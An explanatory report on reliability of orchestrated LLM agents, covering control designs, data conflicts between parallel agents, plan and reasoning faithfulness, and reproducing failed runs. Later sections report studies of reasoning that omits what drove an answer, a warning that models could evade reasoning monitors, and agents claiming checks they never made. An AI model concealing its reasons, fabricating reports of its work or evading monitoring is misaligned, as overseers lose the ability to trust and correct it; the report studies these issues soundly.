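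They also present a comparison between two versions of the 3-billion-parameter model as a test of orchestration. The trained version beat the orchestrated one on four of five criteria. But the trained version had learned from 1,912 travel conversations written by a much stronger model, and the orchestrated version had no training on such conversations, so the training may account for the whole difference. A fairer test would have also run the trained model under the orchestrator.

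Failures are hardest to diagnose in this design. The flowchart is used only to produce training data, and nothing consults it during a conversation. Suppose the shop trained its refund policy into a small model and the model then paid a customer without checking the amount. The engineer would have no plan, flowchart node or prompt instruction to compare with the model's behavior. A transcript would show that the model skipped the check, but not whether the training data lacked it or the model failed to learn it.

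To fix the policy, the engineer has to generate new conversations and retrain the model, which takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight high-end processors or three to four hours on one. The engineer then has to test whether the fix worked and whether it changed anything else. A company could keep the cheap model and still limit the payment tool in code.

### Comparisons that change less

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* comes closer to isolating the effect of outside control. It compared two designs that used the same three models, prompts and tools. Code fixed the order of the stages, the checks and the retries in one design, while the model chose them in the other. It then graded the translated programs with tests from a standard COBOL suite.

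Average accuracy was almost the same whether code or the model controlled the steps (96.6% and 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Model control more often produced a translation that passed every test (91.8% of runs against 90.2% for Sonnet 4.5, and 90.6% against 87.2% for Grok-Code-Fast-1). Code control did better in the worst runs and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For programs that read and write sequential files, a successful translation cost about $40 under code control and more than $140 under model control.

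The paper's counts of passed tests for each module don't add up to its totals, so gaps of one or two points may not mean much. The difference in cost is too large to dismiss because of this discrepancy. The study suggests that, for work with known stages and good tests, outside control saves money without changing quality much.

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared having a model write the complete workflow beforehand as a program with having it choose one tool call at a time. The tests covered 650 company procedures, each with several sets of inputs, 3,220 in all. Choosing step by step was more accurate for every model, but the gap fell from 40.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for Claude Opus 5. Choosing step by step also took 23 times as many model calls across three of the models.

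As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the two designs also give the model different information. The step-by-step agent sees the actual inputs and the result of each call, while the model writing a workflow sees neither. When they showed models what happened when their workflows ran and let them revise the programs, accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points. It rose by about as much on inputs the models had received no feedback on. Part of the gap therefore came from what the model knew when it wrote the plan.

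The same explanation fits a study of rule-following. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, had agents check bank customers' identities as a single loop, a fixed pipeline of three stages, or a lead agent with subagents. All three had the same tools and rules. At each handoff, the next agent could read only a written summary. The researchers counted how often an agent found an important fact, such as a customer's hidden business partner, that then dropped out of the summaries:

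| Model | Single loop | Fixed pipeline | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

The single loop couldn't lose facts this way because it had no handoffs. Qwen lost facts both in the pipeline, where code fixed the order of the steps, and in the third design, where a model chose it. Hidden information therefore seems to explain the losses better than who held control. The gpt-4.1-mini results suggest that better summaries can largely solve the problem. Neither model was good at the job, though, and only 8 of 596 runs finished the task, escalated correctly and broke no critical rule.

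*OrchestraBench* includes a small, direct test of how information affects recovery from errors, using short chains of arithmetic. When an earlier step had passed on a corrupted value, the same model recovered in 67% of runs if it also received the correct value and in 8% if it didn't. Giving the model the right number obviously makes the error easier to fix, but Chen and colleagues also found that retries didn't repair such errors. This suggests that a stricter loop may not make up for missing information.

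### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better experiment could use the refund agent in a simulated shop with a fake payment service. Every version would have the same model, the same tools, the whole procedure in its prompt and the full history of the run. Only control would vary:

1. The model chooses every step.
2. The model chooses every step, but the payment tool rejects any refund above the price paid.
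3. Code chooses every step from a flowchart, with the same limit on payments, and the model does the work within each step.

Comparing the first two versions would show what the coded check adds, and comparing the last two would show what fixing the order adds. Code would have to choose between the flowchart's branches using recorded facts such as the price, because using an extra model call to choose would bring back the routing problem from the LangGraph study.

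A program could do most of the scoring from the payment service's log, without a judge. It could check whether each customer got the right amount, and separately count payments that were too large or came before a required lookup. It should check each action against the records as they stood when the agent acted, as Li and Wang do, because a later correction could hide a violation.

To measure how quickly engineers can diagnose failures, the researchers could plant the same fault, such as an outdated refund policy, in all three versions. They would give the failed runs to engineers who didn't know what was wrong and time how long each took to name the faulty step, without showing any engineer the same fault twice. Every trace would have to contain the same prompts and tool results, or the researchers could mistake the effect of better logging for the effect of outside control.

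The number of runs matters more than it did for Dennis and colleagues, because serious violations should be rare. If 200 runs contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The researchers would need about 3,000 runs of each of the three versions to reliably tell a rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 1,000. An insurance conversation with the whole procedure in the prompt cost 22 cents. At that price, all 9,000 runs would cost about $2,000, so the engineers' time would probably be the main expense.

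## Is ordering the steps enough when agents share files and data?

Suppose the customer complains about order 48213 by email and again by chat, and two refund agents handle the complaints at the same time. Each agent looks up the order, finds that she paid $40 and hasn't had a refund, and requests a $40 refund. Both agents follow the steps in the right order, and both refunds pass the check against the price paid. If each complaint has its own idempotency key, the payment service accepts both refunds and the customer receives $80.

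*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released in October 2026 ahead of publication) argues that such failures occur because today's orchestrators track control flow (which task runs after which) but not data flow (what each task reads and writes). A better model wouldn't necessarily help, because each agent acts correctly on what it has read.

### Footprints and conflicts

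A task's state footprint is everything it reads and writes. Write R_i for the items that task i reads and W_i for the items it writes. Tasks i and j conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, which means that at least one of these overlaps is not empty:

W_i ∩ R_j,  R_i ∩ W_j,  W_i ∩ W_j

The two refund agents conflict because both read the order's past refunds and add to them, whereas two tasks that only read the same refund policy don't. Mraz and colleagues call a schedule conflict-ordered if it puts one task before the other in every conflicting pair. In such a schedule, the second refund agent would look up the order only after the first had paid.

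Such conflicts can cause two kinds of error that databases have long had to prevent. In a stale read, a program acts on information that has since changed. In a lost update, one program's write erases another's. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that agents are especially prone to both, because a model may reason for minutes between reading a file and changing it.

### Removing a field from Django

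Mraz and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django has a component called Signal, which used to accept an argument named providing_args and store it as a field. The job is to remove both, and the plan has three stages:

1. Task T0 removes the argument and the field from Signal.
2. Tasks T1, T2 and T3 run in parallel. Each updates the code that uses Signal in one part of Django, along with its tests.
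3. A final step merges the work and runs the full test suite.

Every agent finishes its own task, but the combined result has two errors. First, T2's part of Django contains debugging code that still reads the deleted field. The plan covered code that passes the old argument but not code that reads the field, so the error stays hidden until the final tests run that code. Second, T1 and T2 both edit a shared test file, and one version silently overwrites the other. The tests still pass in this case, but they run with the wrong setup or skip something they should have covered. The second error seems worse because an engineer who sees the tests pass has no reason to look for it.

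To prevent the first error, the plan needed a check on whether any code still relied on the field. Task order didn't cause that error, because T2 already ran after T0. Putting T1 before T2 would stop them from writing at the same time, but T2 could still erase T1's changes if it worked from an older copy of the file. A person or an agent has to combine the two edits so that both sets of tests still pass.

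The example also shows that conflict-ordering, as Mraz and colleagues define it, isn't quite enough. T0 and T2 conflict but already run one after the other, so they meet the definition. The orchestrator would also have to use the footprints, for example to tell T2 that T0 had deleted something in T2's code.

### Three scopes of state

Footprints are hard to track partly because the state is in several places. Mraz and colleagues distinguish three scopes:

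| Scope | Examples | Who can observe it? | Can software reverse it? | Can software reproduce it after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Context, unsaved edits | Only the agent | Yes, from a snapshot or sandbox | Files, but not the context |
| Orchestrator | Plan, status of each task | The orchestrator | Yes | Yes, from its log |
| External | Code repositories, databases, payment services | Everyone with access | Only if the change is still provisional; otherwise it needs a compensating action | Only if the operation is idempotent |

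If T2 crashed after considering several edits but before making any, the repository would be unchanged, but T2's decisions would be lost unless durable execution had stored every model reply.

A single refund involves all three scopes. The price is in the agent's context, the orchestrator marks "pay" as done, and the payment service moves the money. To undo the refund, software has to return all three to the same point. If it reversed the payment but left "pay" marked as done, a later run could skip the payment and the customer would get no refund.

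### Four coding tasks

Mraz and colleagues tested four ways of scheduling the same kind of work:

- Sequential: one task at a time.
- Uncoordinated: as many tasks at once as possible, with few of the plan's dependencies enforced.
- Task-ordered: parallel work that follows the order in the plan.
- Conflict-ordered: parallel work that also respects conflicts over data.

The experiment used four coding tasks based on GitHub issues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 alternating as planner and worker, and averaged the results over five runs. The planner couldn't revise its plan during a run.

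In the first task, the issue listed the cause of the bug and the files to fix. Even uncoordinated agents completed it, because later agents repaired earlier faults. They finished up to 2.4 times faster than sequential ones. On the second and third tasks, every planner produced a plan that tried to fix the wrong thing, and these plans failed under every schedule.

The fourth task was the Django job, with a plan written by a person:

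| Schedule | Time compared with sequential | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 100% | Succeeded |
| Task-ordered | About 60% | Stale reads and overwritten files |
| Conflict-ordered, with a repaired plan | About 81% (1.23 times faster) | Succeeded with both models |

Respecting the conflicts therefore gave up about half the time that parallel work had saved. Token costs were similar to the sequential run's.

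The sequential run also succeeded, although it tracked no footprints. Each agent presumably saw the files as the previous one had left them and adapted. So a strict order can be enough in practice, and on this task the advantage of tracking conflicts was speed.

To repair the plan, the researchers gave the failed version back to the planner, which then identified the missing dependencies. An orchestrator wouldn't have a failed plan to work from on its first attempt. The result shows that a plan with the right dependencies works, but not that software can find those dependencies before a failure. Mraz and colleagues propose an orchestrator that records footprints as agents work, but they haven't built one.

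### Hidden state in a single agent's tools

One agent can run into the same trouble if its tools share state. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, had six models answer questions about factory welds, such as which of eight welds was the first made with a tool that was no longer new. The agent had to load a weld and then call other tools, which acted on whichever weld it had loaded last.

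Each model made 18 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each got all 18 right, and o4-mini got 17. But gpt-4.1-mini got only 12 and gpt-4.1 got 7, although a short script could answer every question.

The researchers then reran four of the six tasks with full logging, and 15 of 72 attempts failed. In nine of those failures, one of the two GPT-4.1 models had loaded all eight welds in a row before reading anything. Every reading described the eighth weld, and the model answered with the first one on the list. The model had followed the rule to load before reading, but each load had overwritten the state that the readings depended on.

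By default, gpt-4.1 could request several tool calls in one turn. With a limit of one call per turn, its score rose from 25/60 to 60/60. This is strong evidence that the model could do the task and that batching calls caused most of the errors.

A tool could instead require the agent to name the weld in every call, which would remove the hidden state. Ajenifujah and colleagues haven't tested this design, so its benefit is only a plausible guess. It should also make traces easier to read. If a refund agent calls pay(40), an engineer has to search backwards for the order it opened last, whereas pay(order=48213, amount=40) includes the order. The model could still name the wrong order, but the mistake would be visible in the trace.

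### Why footprints are hard to track

Mraz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list in advance everything an agent will read and write, because the agent decides as it goes. The system *Claim Plane* has coding agents declare their intended changes before they write, but an agent may not foresee them all. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent sees through its tools and instructions.

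It is difficult to tell which shared data an agent used at each step. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) logged what agents requested from a shared store. On the main workload, the requests in a single step covered only 26.1% of the items that agents said they had used in that step. A log of the whole session covered 99.8%, so agents were probably relying on text already in their context. Both figures are rough, since agents often claimed to have used items they hadn't.

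Recording everything also creates false alarms. Agents often search a whole repository, so almost any change by another agent affects something they have read. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured what it costs to deal with conflicts in the two standard ways, and compared them with a method of their own. They tested ten pairs of office and server tasks, each designed to conflict:

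| Method | Speed compared with sequential | Tokens compared with sequential | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Lock whatever an agent reads or writes | 1.04× | Higher | Agents often blocked each other |
| Restart an agent after a conflict | 0.93× | 1.83× | Finished work went to waste |
| Notify the agent (CoAgent) | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged about 5% of cases |

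In one pair, the first agent had to replace a faulty software version on several services, while the second made a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the first replaced it, and the first listed the services before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the copy still had the fault. The agents never wrote to the same item, so giving each its own area to write in wouldn't have helped. CoAgent notified the second agent that the version had changed, and the agent corrected that one setting. The pair finished in 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 in sequence and 63.7 with a restart.

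The researchers built these pairs to conflict, so the 13% is weak evidence about ordinary work. A 5% rate of misjudgment would be too high for payments. CoAgent avoids that risk by delaying any action it can't undo until all the agents ahead in its fixed order have finished.

### Working in sequence or in separate copies

Many developers avoid sharing. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants split up their work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's outputs. Another option is to use one agent at a time, which for coding often lowers quality only slightly. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that parallel subagents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more tests on randomly chosen jobs, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

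Parallel work may not save time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks with and without parallel subagents. All three took longer on average with subagents, although subagents raised the share of tests passed on the largest tasks. The paper identifies 804 coordination failures, and the largest group (267) involved shared state or merging.

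A team that wants agents to work in parallel can give each one its own copy of the code. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on reproducing research papers. The agents scored 63.3%, against 57.2% for a single agent, but took 15% longer and cost about twice as much. Without separate copies, they scored 55.5%, according to Yang and colleagues. Geng and Neubig's system also made agents wait for work they depended on and test their code before merging it.

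Separate copies delay some conflicts until the merge, which may not reveal them. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example in which one agent adds a price cache while another adds a function that updates prices only in the database. Each change works alone and the two merge cleanly, but after an update the program still returns the old price.

Xia and colleagues then changed 12 Django functions while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old versions. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A short message describing the change let the model avoid the failure in 82% of runs. But when agents redid 417 pairs of real Django changes, only 1 of 834 runs had such a conflict. Developers had already reviewed the original changes, and that review may have removed the conflicts, so the rate for agents working in parallel on new code is unknown.

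Agents can't work on separate copies of a customer's bank account, so the shop needs another way to prevent the two $40 refunds. It doesn't have to track everything the agents read, because only the order's refund total matters. The payment tool can lock the order, add up its past refunds, and reject any payment that would take the total above $40. The tool must keep the lock until the payment is on record.

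## Do written plans and reasoning show what drove the agent?

A payment tool can reject a wrong refund even if nobody knows why the agent requested it. To fix the agent itself, an engineer needs to know what led the model to enter 48213. The model's plan and reasoning often contain useful clues, but agents frequently depart from their plans, and their reasoning can leave out whatever changed the answer.

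### Four records of one refund

Suppose the trace of the faulty refund contains all of the following:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | "Set the amount to the price paid" | Whether the model followed the plan |
| Reasoning text | "She paid $40, so she gets the full $40 back" | Whether this text determined the number entered |
| Provider's summary of the reasoning | "Working out the refund from the order" | What the full reasoning said |
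| Inputs and actions | An order record with the price 40, then a tool call with the amount 48213 | Why the model entered that number |

The mistake appears only in the tool call, but the reasoning helps locate its cause. It suggests that the model read the price correctly and went wrong while filling in the amount. If the same tool call had followed reasoning that contained "amount: 48213," the model would more likely have misread the order record, and the developer might try relabeling the record's fields.

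The engineer can test a suspected cause by changing it. For example, the engineer could change the order number in the saved record to 48977, run "set amount" a few thousand times, and look at the rare wrong amounts. If they were now 48977, the model would almost certainly be copying the order number, and this result would be much better evidence than any explanation the model wrote.

### What providers let developers see

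The largest providers encrypt the full reasoning and offer developers a summary, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*:

| Models | What developers can read | Is it on by default? | Does the model keep its reasoning from earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later | A summary | No | Yes, by default |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | A summary, for models that support it | No | On newer models, if the developer selects this |
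| Gemini 3 | A summary | No | Yes, if the developer sends it back or Google stores the conversation |

The developer sends the encrypted text back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it so that the model can continue its reasoning. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes the setting that carries reasoning across turns, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the feature as supported. A model may therefore base a decision on text that the developer cannot read.

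Anthropic uses a different model to summarize Claude's reasoning. It says the summary preserves the key ideas, but the summary may omit a detail an engineer needs, such as a single number. Several current Claude models may refuse if asked to put their reasoning in the answer instead. Some models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. If the developer turns on summaries, these updates arrive in the same format as summarized reasoning, with no label to distinguish them.

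Encryption also makes experiments harder. According to an Anthropic support article, developers with affected accounts get an error if they change a message that comes before a block of reasoning and then send that block back. They can drop the block, but the model then continues without it. An engineer who changes the order number in a saved conversation may therefore have to run the test without the reasoning that preceded the original mistake.

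Open-weight models, which companies can run on their own machines, give developers more access to the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that developers can read all the reasoning these models write but shouldn't show it to users. Fireworks AI, which hosts such models, lets developers choose whether Qwen models receive their reasoning from earlier turns.

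### When earlier reasoning disappears

Even reasoning that the model could once read may be gone by the time someone asks about it. Suppose a customer returns one of the two items on a $40 order. The model works out that the item cost $15 and refunds that amount, but records the calculation only in its reasoning. Ten turns later, the harness has cleared the old reasoning to save space, and the customer asks why she didn't get $40. The model can see that it refunded $15 but not why. It may invent a plausible explanation, or decide that it made a mistake and refund another $25.

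Asking the agent to explain itself has the same problem, because the answer is new text based on whatever remains in the context. Compaction may keep a decision but drop the reason for it. Switching models can also remove reasoning. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.2, so if a harness switches from Fable to Opus halfway through a job, Opus gets the earlier actions without the reasoning behind them.

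Claude Code lost reasoning this way in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, explains that the agent normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, every later request in that session cleared the reasoning again, keeping only the latest block of it. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost its reasoning from the current turn.

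Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why," as Anthropic puts it. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which Anthropic thinks happened because the missing blocks prevented the reuse of cached prompts.

Several things made the cause hard to find. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, which also drew complaints. The two changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to describe a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

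Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on April 10. Anthropic doesn't say which clue led them to it. Afterwards, they had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

Because of the bug, each request included an instruction for Anthropic's servers to discard the older reasoning. A log of the messages alone might therefore have looked complete even though the model received only part of them. To catch such a fault, a developer should also log each request's settings and how much of the prompt came from the cache, both of which can be checked without reading the reasoning.

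### Do agents follow their own plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in the context. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched every recognizable step of the plan in the right order, allowing extra actions in between.

| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan, by model |
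|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text-based game | 22–27% |
| Web tasks from Mind2Web | 28–45% |
| Software fixes from SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% |
| Web tasks from WebArena | 42–68% |

The models kept to longer plans less often. In the household game, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as following a plan. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with them was about the same. Skipping a step can also be sensible, for example when the customer already has her money. Still, the rates are low enough that an engineer shouldn't treat a plan as a record of what happened, at least with models like these.

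Having code carry out the plan guarantees the order of the steps but not that the agent finishes them. When code worked through plans with nested subgoals in the household game, agents completed every step within their budget in only 30–41% of tasks. An engineer still needs the record of actions to see how far the agent got.

A plan can also match the actions without having caused them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard prompt told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. They scored each run by combining three measures:

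PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. POC is the share that first appear in the right order, and PPF falls if the agent adds phases the plan doesn't include. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has covered two of the four planned phases. It scores 0.5 for PPC, 0.5 for POC and 1 for PPF, or about 0.63 overall.

Without the plan in the prompt, the model Devstral-small still went through the four phases in most runs, probably because it had learned them in training. A high score with the plan in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the plan drove the agent. When told to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway.

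A plan can also help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest plan compliance of the four models, yet it solved far fewer problems without the plan. To find out how much a plan mattered, an engineer can remove or change it and see what the agent does. This is more reliable than comparing the plan with the agent's actions, which isn't enough on its own.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. This may be because a plan loses influence as the context fills up, although the reminders might help for other reasons. Newer models may need reminders less, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's to-do reminders.

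### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning reveals what changed its answer by adding a hint to a question. The hint points to a wrong answer, for example through a tag that marks that answer as peer-reviewed. If the model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted answer with it, the hint very likely caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

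*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this approach to open-weight reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, compared with about 12% for someone who also read the reasoning. This is a strong argument for companies to keep the reasoning where they can.

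But the study used keywords to count any reference to the hint, and reasoning can mention a hint without acknowledging that the answer relied on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Three judge models decide whether the reasoning depends on the hint to reach the answer, and a mention that only questions or dismisses the hint doesn't count. But the judges see only the first 4,000 characters, so they may miss reliance on the hint that appears later. Both methods examine the model's reasoning itself rather than a provider's summary of it, so the 12% is weak evidence of how often someone reading a summary would miss the cause.

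Training also affects what a model's reasoning reveals. *CRoS* (2026) proposes a training method intended to make reasoning more faithful. In one of its examples, two models solve a problem correctly on their own but switch to the same wrong answer when the user's message suggests it. The reasoning of the model trained with the new method mentions the suggested answer, while the reasoning of the other, trained with a different method, doesn't disclose that the answer came from the user. The examples are hand-picked and don't show how often this happens, but they show that two agents can fail for the same reason and leave very different traces.

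None of these hints involved a model trying to hide something. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra warns that models that do try to hide something could evade software that monitors their reasoning, but this warning is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

### Does the action follow the reasoning?

Reasoning that omits a cause can still affect what the agent does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with small models and files that could be locked or unlocked. In one version, the lock changed once after the prompt had described it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the file that was now locked in 17 cases and the unlocked one in 4. When it reasoned first, it tried to move the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked one in 37. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with text that reached a different conclusion, the model's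 action largely followed the new text.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) got a similar result in simple grid worlds by inserting reasoning from other decisions. But changes in the agents' reported beliefs during a decision didn't consistently explain changes in the action they preferred. The researchers conclude that agents sometimes fail even when they have the information they need. The refund agent may be an example, since it had the correct price in its context.

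These experiments support reading the agent's reasoning because they show that it can affect the action, but not that it includes every influence. A misleading hint could affect both without appearing in the text.

An agent's action sometimes contradicts its stated reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), poker agents stated their chance of winning, the chance they needed to justify staying in the hand, and a rule to raise the bet if the first exceeded the second by more than five percentage points. In one hand, an agent estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%. It had just restated the rule but matched the bet instead of raising.

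The researchers found 218 decisions like this, and in all but one the agent played more cautiously than its rule required. The reasoning showed that the agents had failed to apply their own rule. An engineer who saw only the bets might have blamed only poor estimates of the chance of winning.

This check works even if the reasoning doesn't show what drove the agent, because it only compares the agent's stated numbers with its decision. A developer could similarly require the refund agent to state the price paid before setting the refund amount, and have code flag any mismatch. But the code should use the price in the order record to approve the payment, because the agent may also misstate the price.

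### Claims without evidence

People who use agents every day also distrust what agents report about their own work. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for 40 minutes each. Eight were software engineers, and the others were product managers and designers. Participants questioned the reliability of agents' summaries and said that traces often listed actions the agent claimed to have taken, without verifiable evidence. They preferred records of observable actions and states.

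In the refund example, the agent might report "I checked the amount against the price" even though the trace contains no comparison. The model could have compared the numbers in its hidden reasoning, or it could have made the claim up. If the comparison were a separate tool call that recorded both numbers, the trace would show whether it took place.

Yan and colleagues don't say how many participants raised this complaint, and they didn't check the agents' claims against what had happened. Their interviews are good evidence that some experienced users distrust these reports, but they don't show how often the reports are false.

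The same participants also found plain logs inadequate. Logs showed failed commands and compilation errors but not how these related to earlier plans and actions, so users had to find the cause through further debugging. An engineer can use reasoning text to identify a possible connection, then check it against the recorded inputs and actions. This seems the best way to use reasoning text, because a wrong suggestion then wastes some time but doesn't determine the engineer's conclusion.

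### Measuring what each record adds

To find out how much reasoning text helps, researchers could plant known faults in runs of an open-weight model, whose full reasoning they can save. They might give a refund agent an outdated policy in one run and a misleading note from a colleague in another. Engineers who didn't know about the faults would then try to identify the causes from one of four versions of each trace:

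1. Inputs and actions only.
2. Inputs and actions, plus a summary of the reasoning written by another model.
3. Inputs and actions, plus the full reasoning.
4. Inputs and actions, plus plausible reasoning from a different run that ended in the same action.

The second and third versions would show how much a summary loses, and the fourth would show how easily plausible text misleads people. The researchers should also report results separately for faults that the reasoning mentions and faults that it omits, because an average could hide large benefits in one group and harm in the other.

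If engineers named the right cause 60% of the time from inputs and actions alone, the researchers would need roughly 80 diagnoses with the reasoning text and 80 without it to reliably detect a rise to 80%. They should also record how long each diagnosis took and how confident the engineer was, because reasoning text might make engineers faster and more confident without making them right more often. A company that used the text to approve fixes would then be worse off.

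## Can a failed run be reproduced?

To test a suspected cause, whether the suspicion came from reasoning text or from the recorded actions, an engineer has to get the agent back into the situation in which it failed. Rerunning the task often gives a different result, even with random sampling turned off. Software can replay the recorded run exactly if it only returns stored results. But to change something and see what happens next, the engineer also has to restore everything the later steps depend on, and it is hard to check that nothing is missing.

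### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token of a model's output. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should get the same answer.

In practice it often doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives this example:

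(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

The main cause of the variation turned out to be batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software may add numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the processor's cores work in parallel and the numbers get added in whatever order the cores finish, but when the lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical.

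The lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

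Caching can also change an answer. Servers often store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which saves a lot of work with agents because each turn resends the conversation so far. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change the output even when the server handles one request at a time. A rerun may differ from the original just because part of the prompt is already in the cache. *Vosti* (2026) argues that repeatable output requires control over the scheduler and the cache as well as the arithmetic.

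Agent runs also vary for reasons outside the model. A website may return a page in the morning and an error in the afternoon, and a login may expire. If two lookups run in parallel, their results may enter the context in a different order from one run to the next. No setting on the model server can prevent these differences.

### What providers offer now

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can get repeatable output. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has an optional mode in which batch size doesn't affect the answer, as described in its *Batch Invariance* documentation. The mode is still in beta, and the vLLM project has tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. It also works at higher temperatures if the developer sets a seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.

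This mode slows the server. In the lab's test, a batch that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another serving program. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs repeatable output can slow every other request in its batch, cutting throughput by 56% in one test. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to a fixed shape, and processed 15% to 324% more work than the batch-invariant method.

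A slowdown of a third hardly matters to an engineer debugging one failure. But the production run must have used the same mode, or the engineer can make test runs repeatable but not reproduce the original failure.

Developers who use hosted models get weaker assurances. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that setting a seed makes output "(mostly) deterministic" and that a fingerprint shows when OpenAI has changed its systems. According to a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and doesn't offer it in the newer one. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Cohere promises the same tokens for consecutive requests with the same seed, but only until it updates the model. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for Claude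 Fable 5.2, and some values cause an error.

The model may also change. A name ending in "latest" can point to a new version after an update, so the trace should record a dated version where one exists, like those in Anthropic's *All models*. Even with a dated version, the software around the model can change. In 2023, OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* told developers that changes to the numerical setup of its servers "may happen a few times a year."

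### The result, the path or the state

Identical text is often more than an engineer needs. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose comparing only the properties that later steps use. Write π(y) for those properties of a result y. Two results are then equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′)

For the refund, π might keep the order number and amount but ignore the wording of the email. Two runs that both pay $48,213 would then count as the same failure. But someone has to choose the properties beforehand, and may leave out one that matters.

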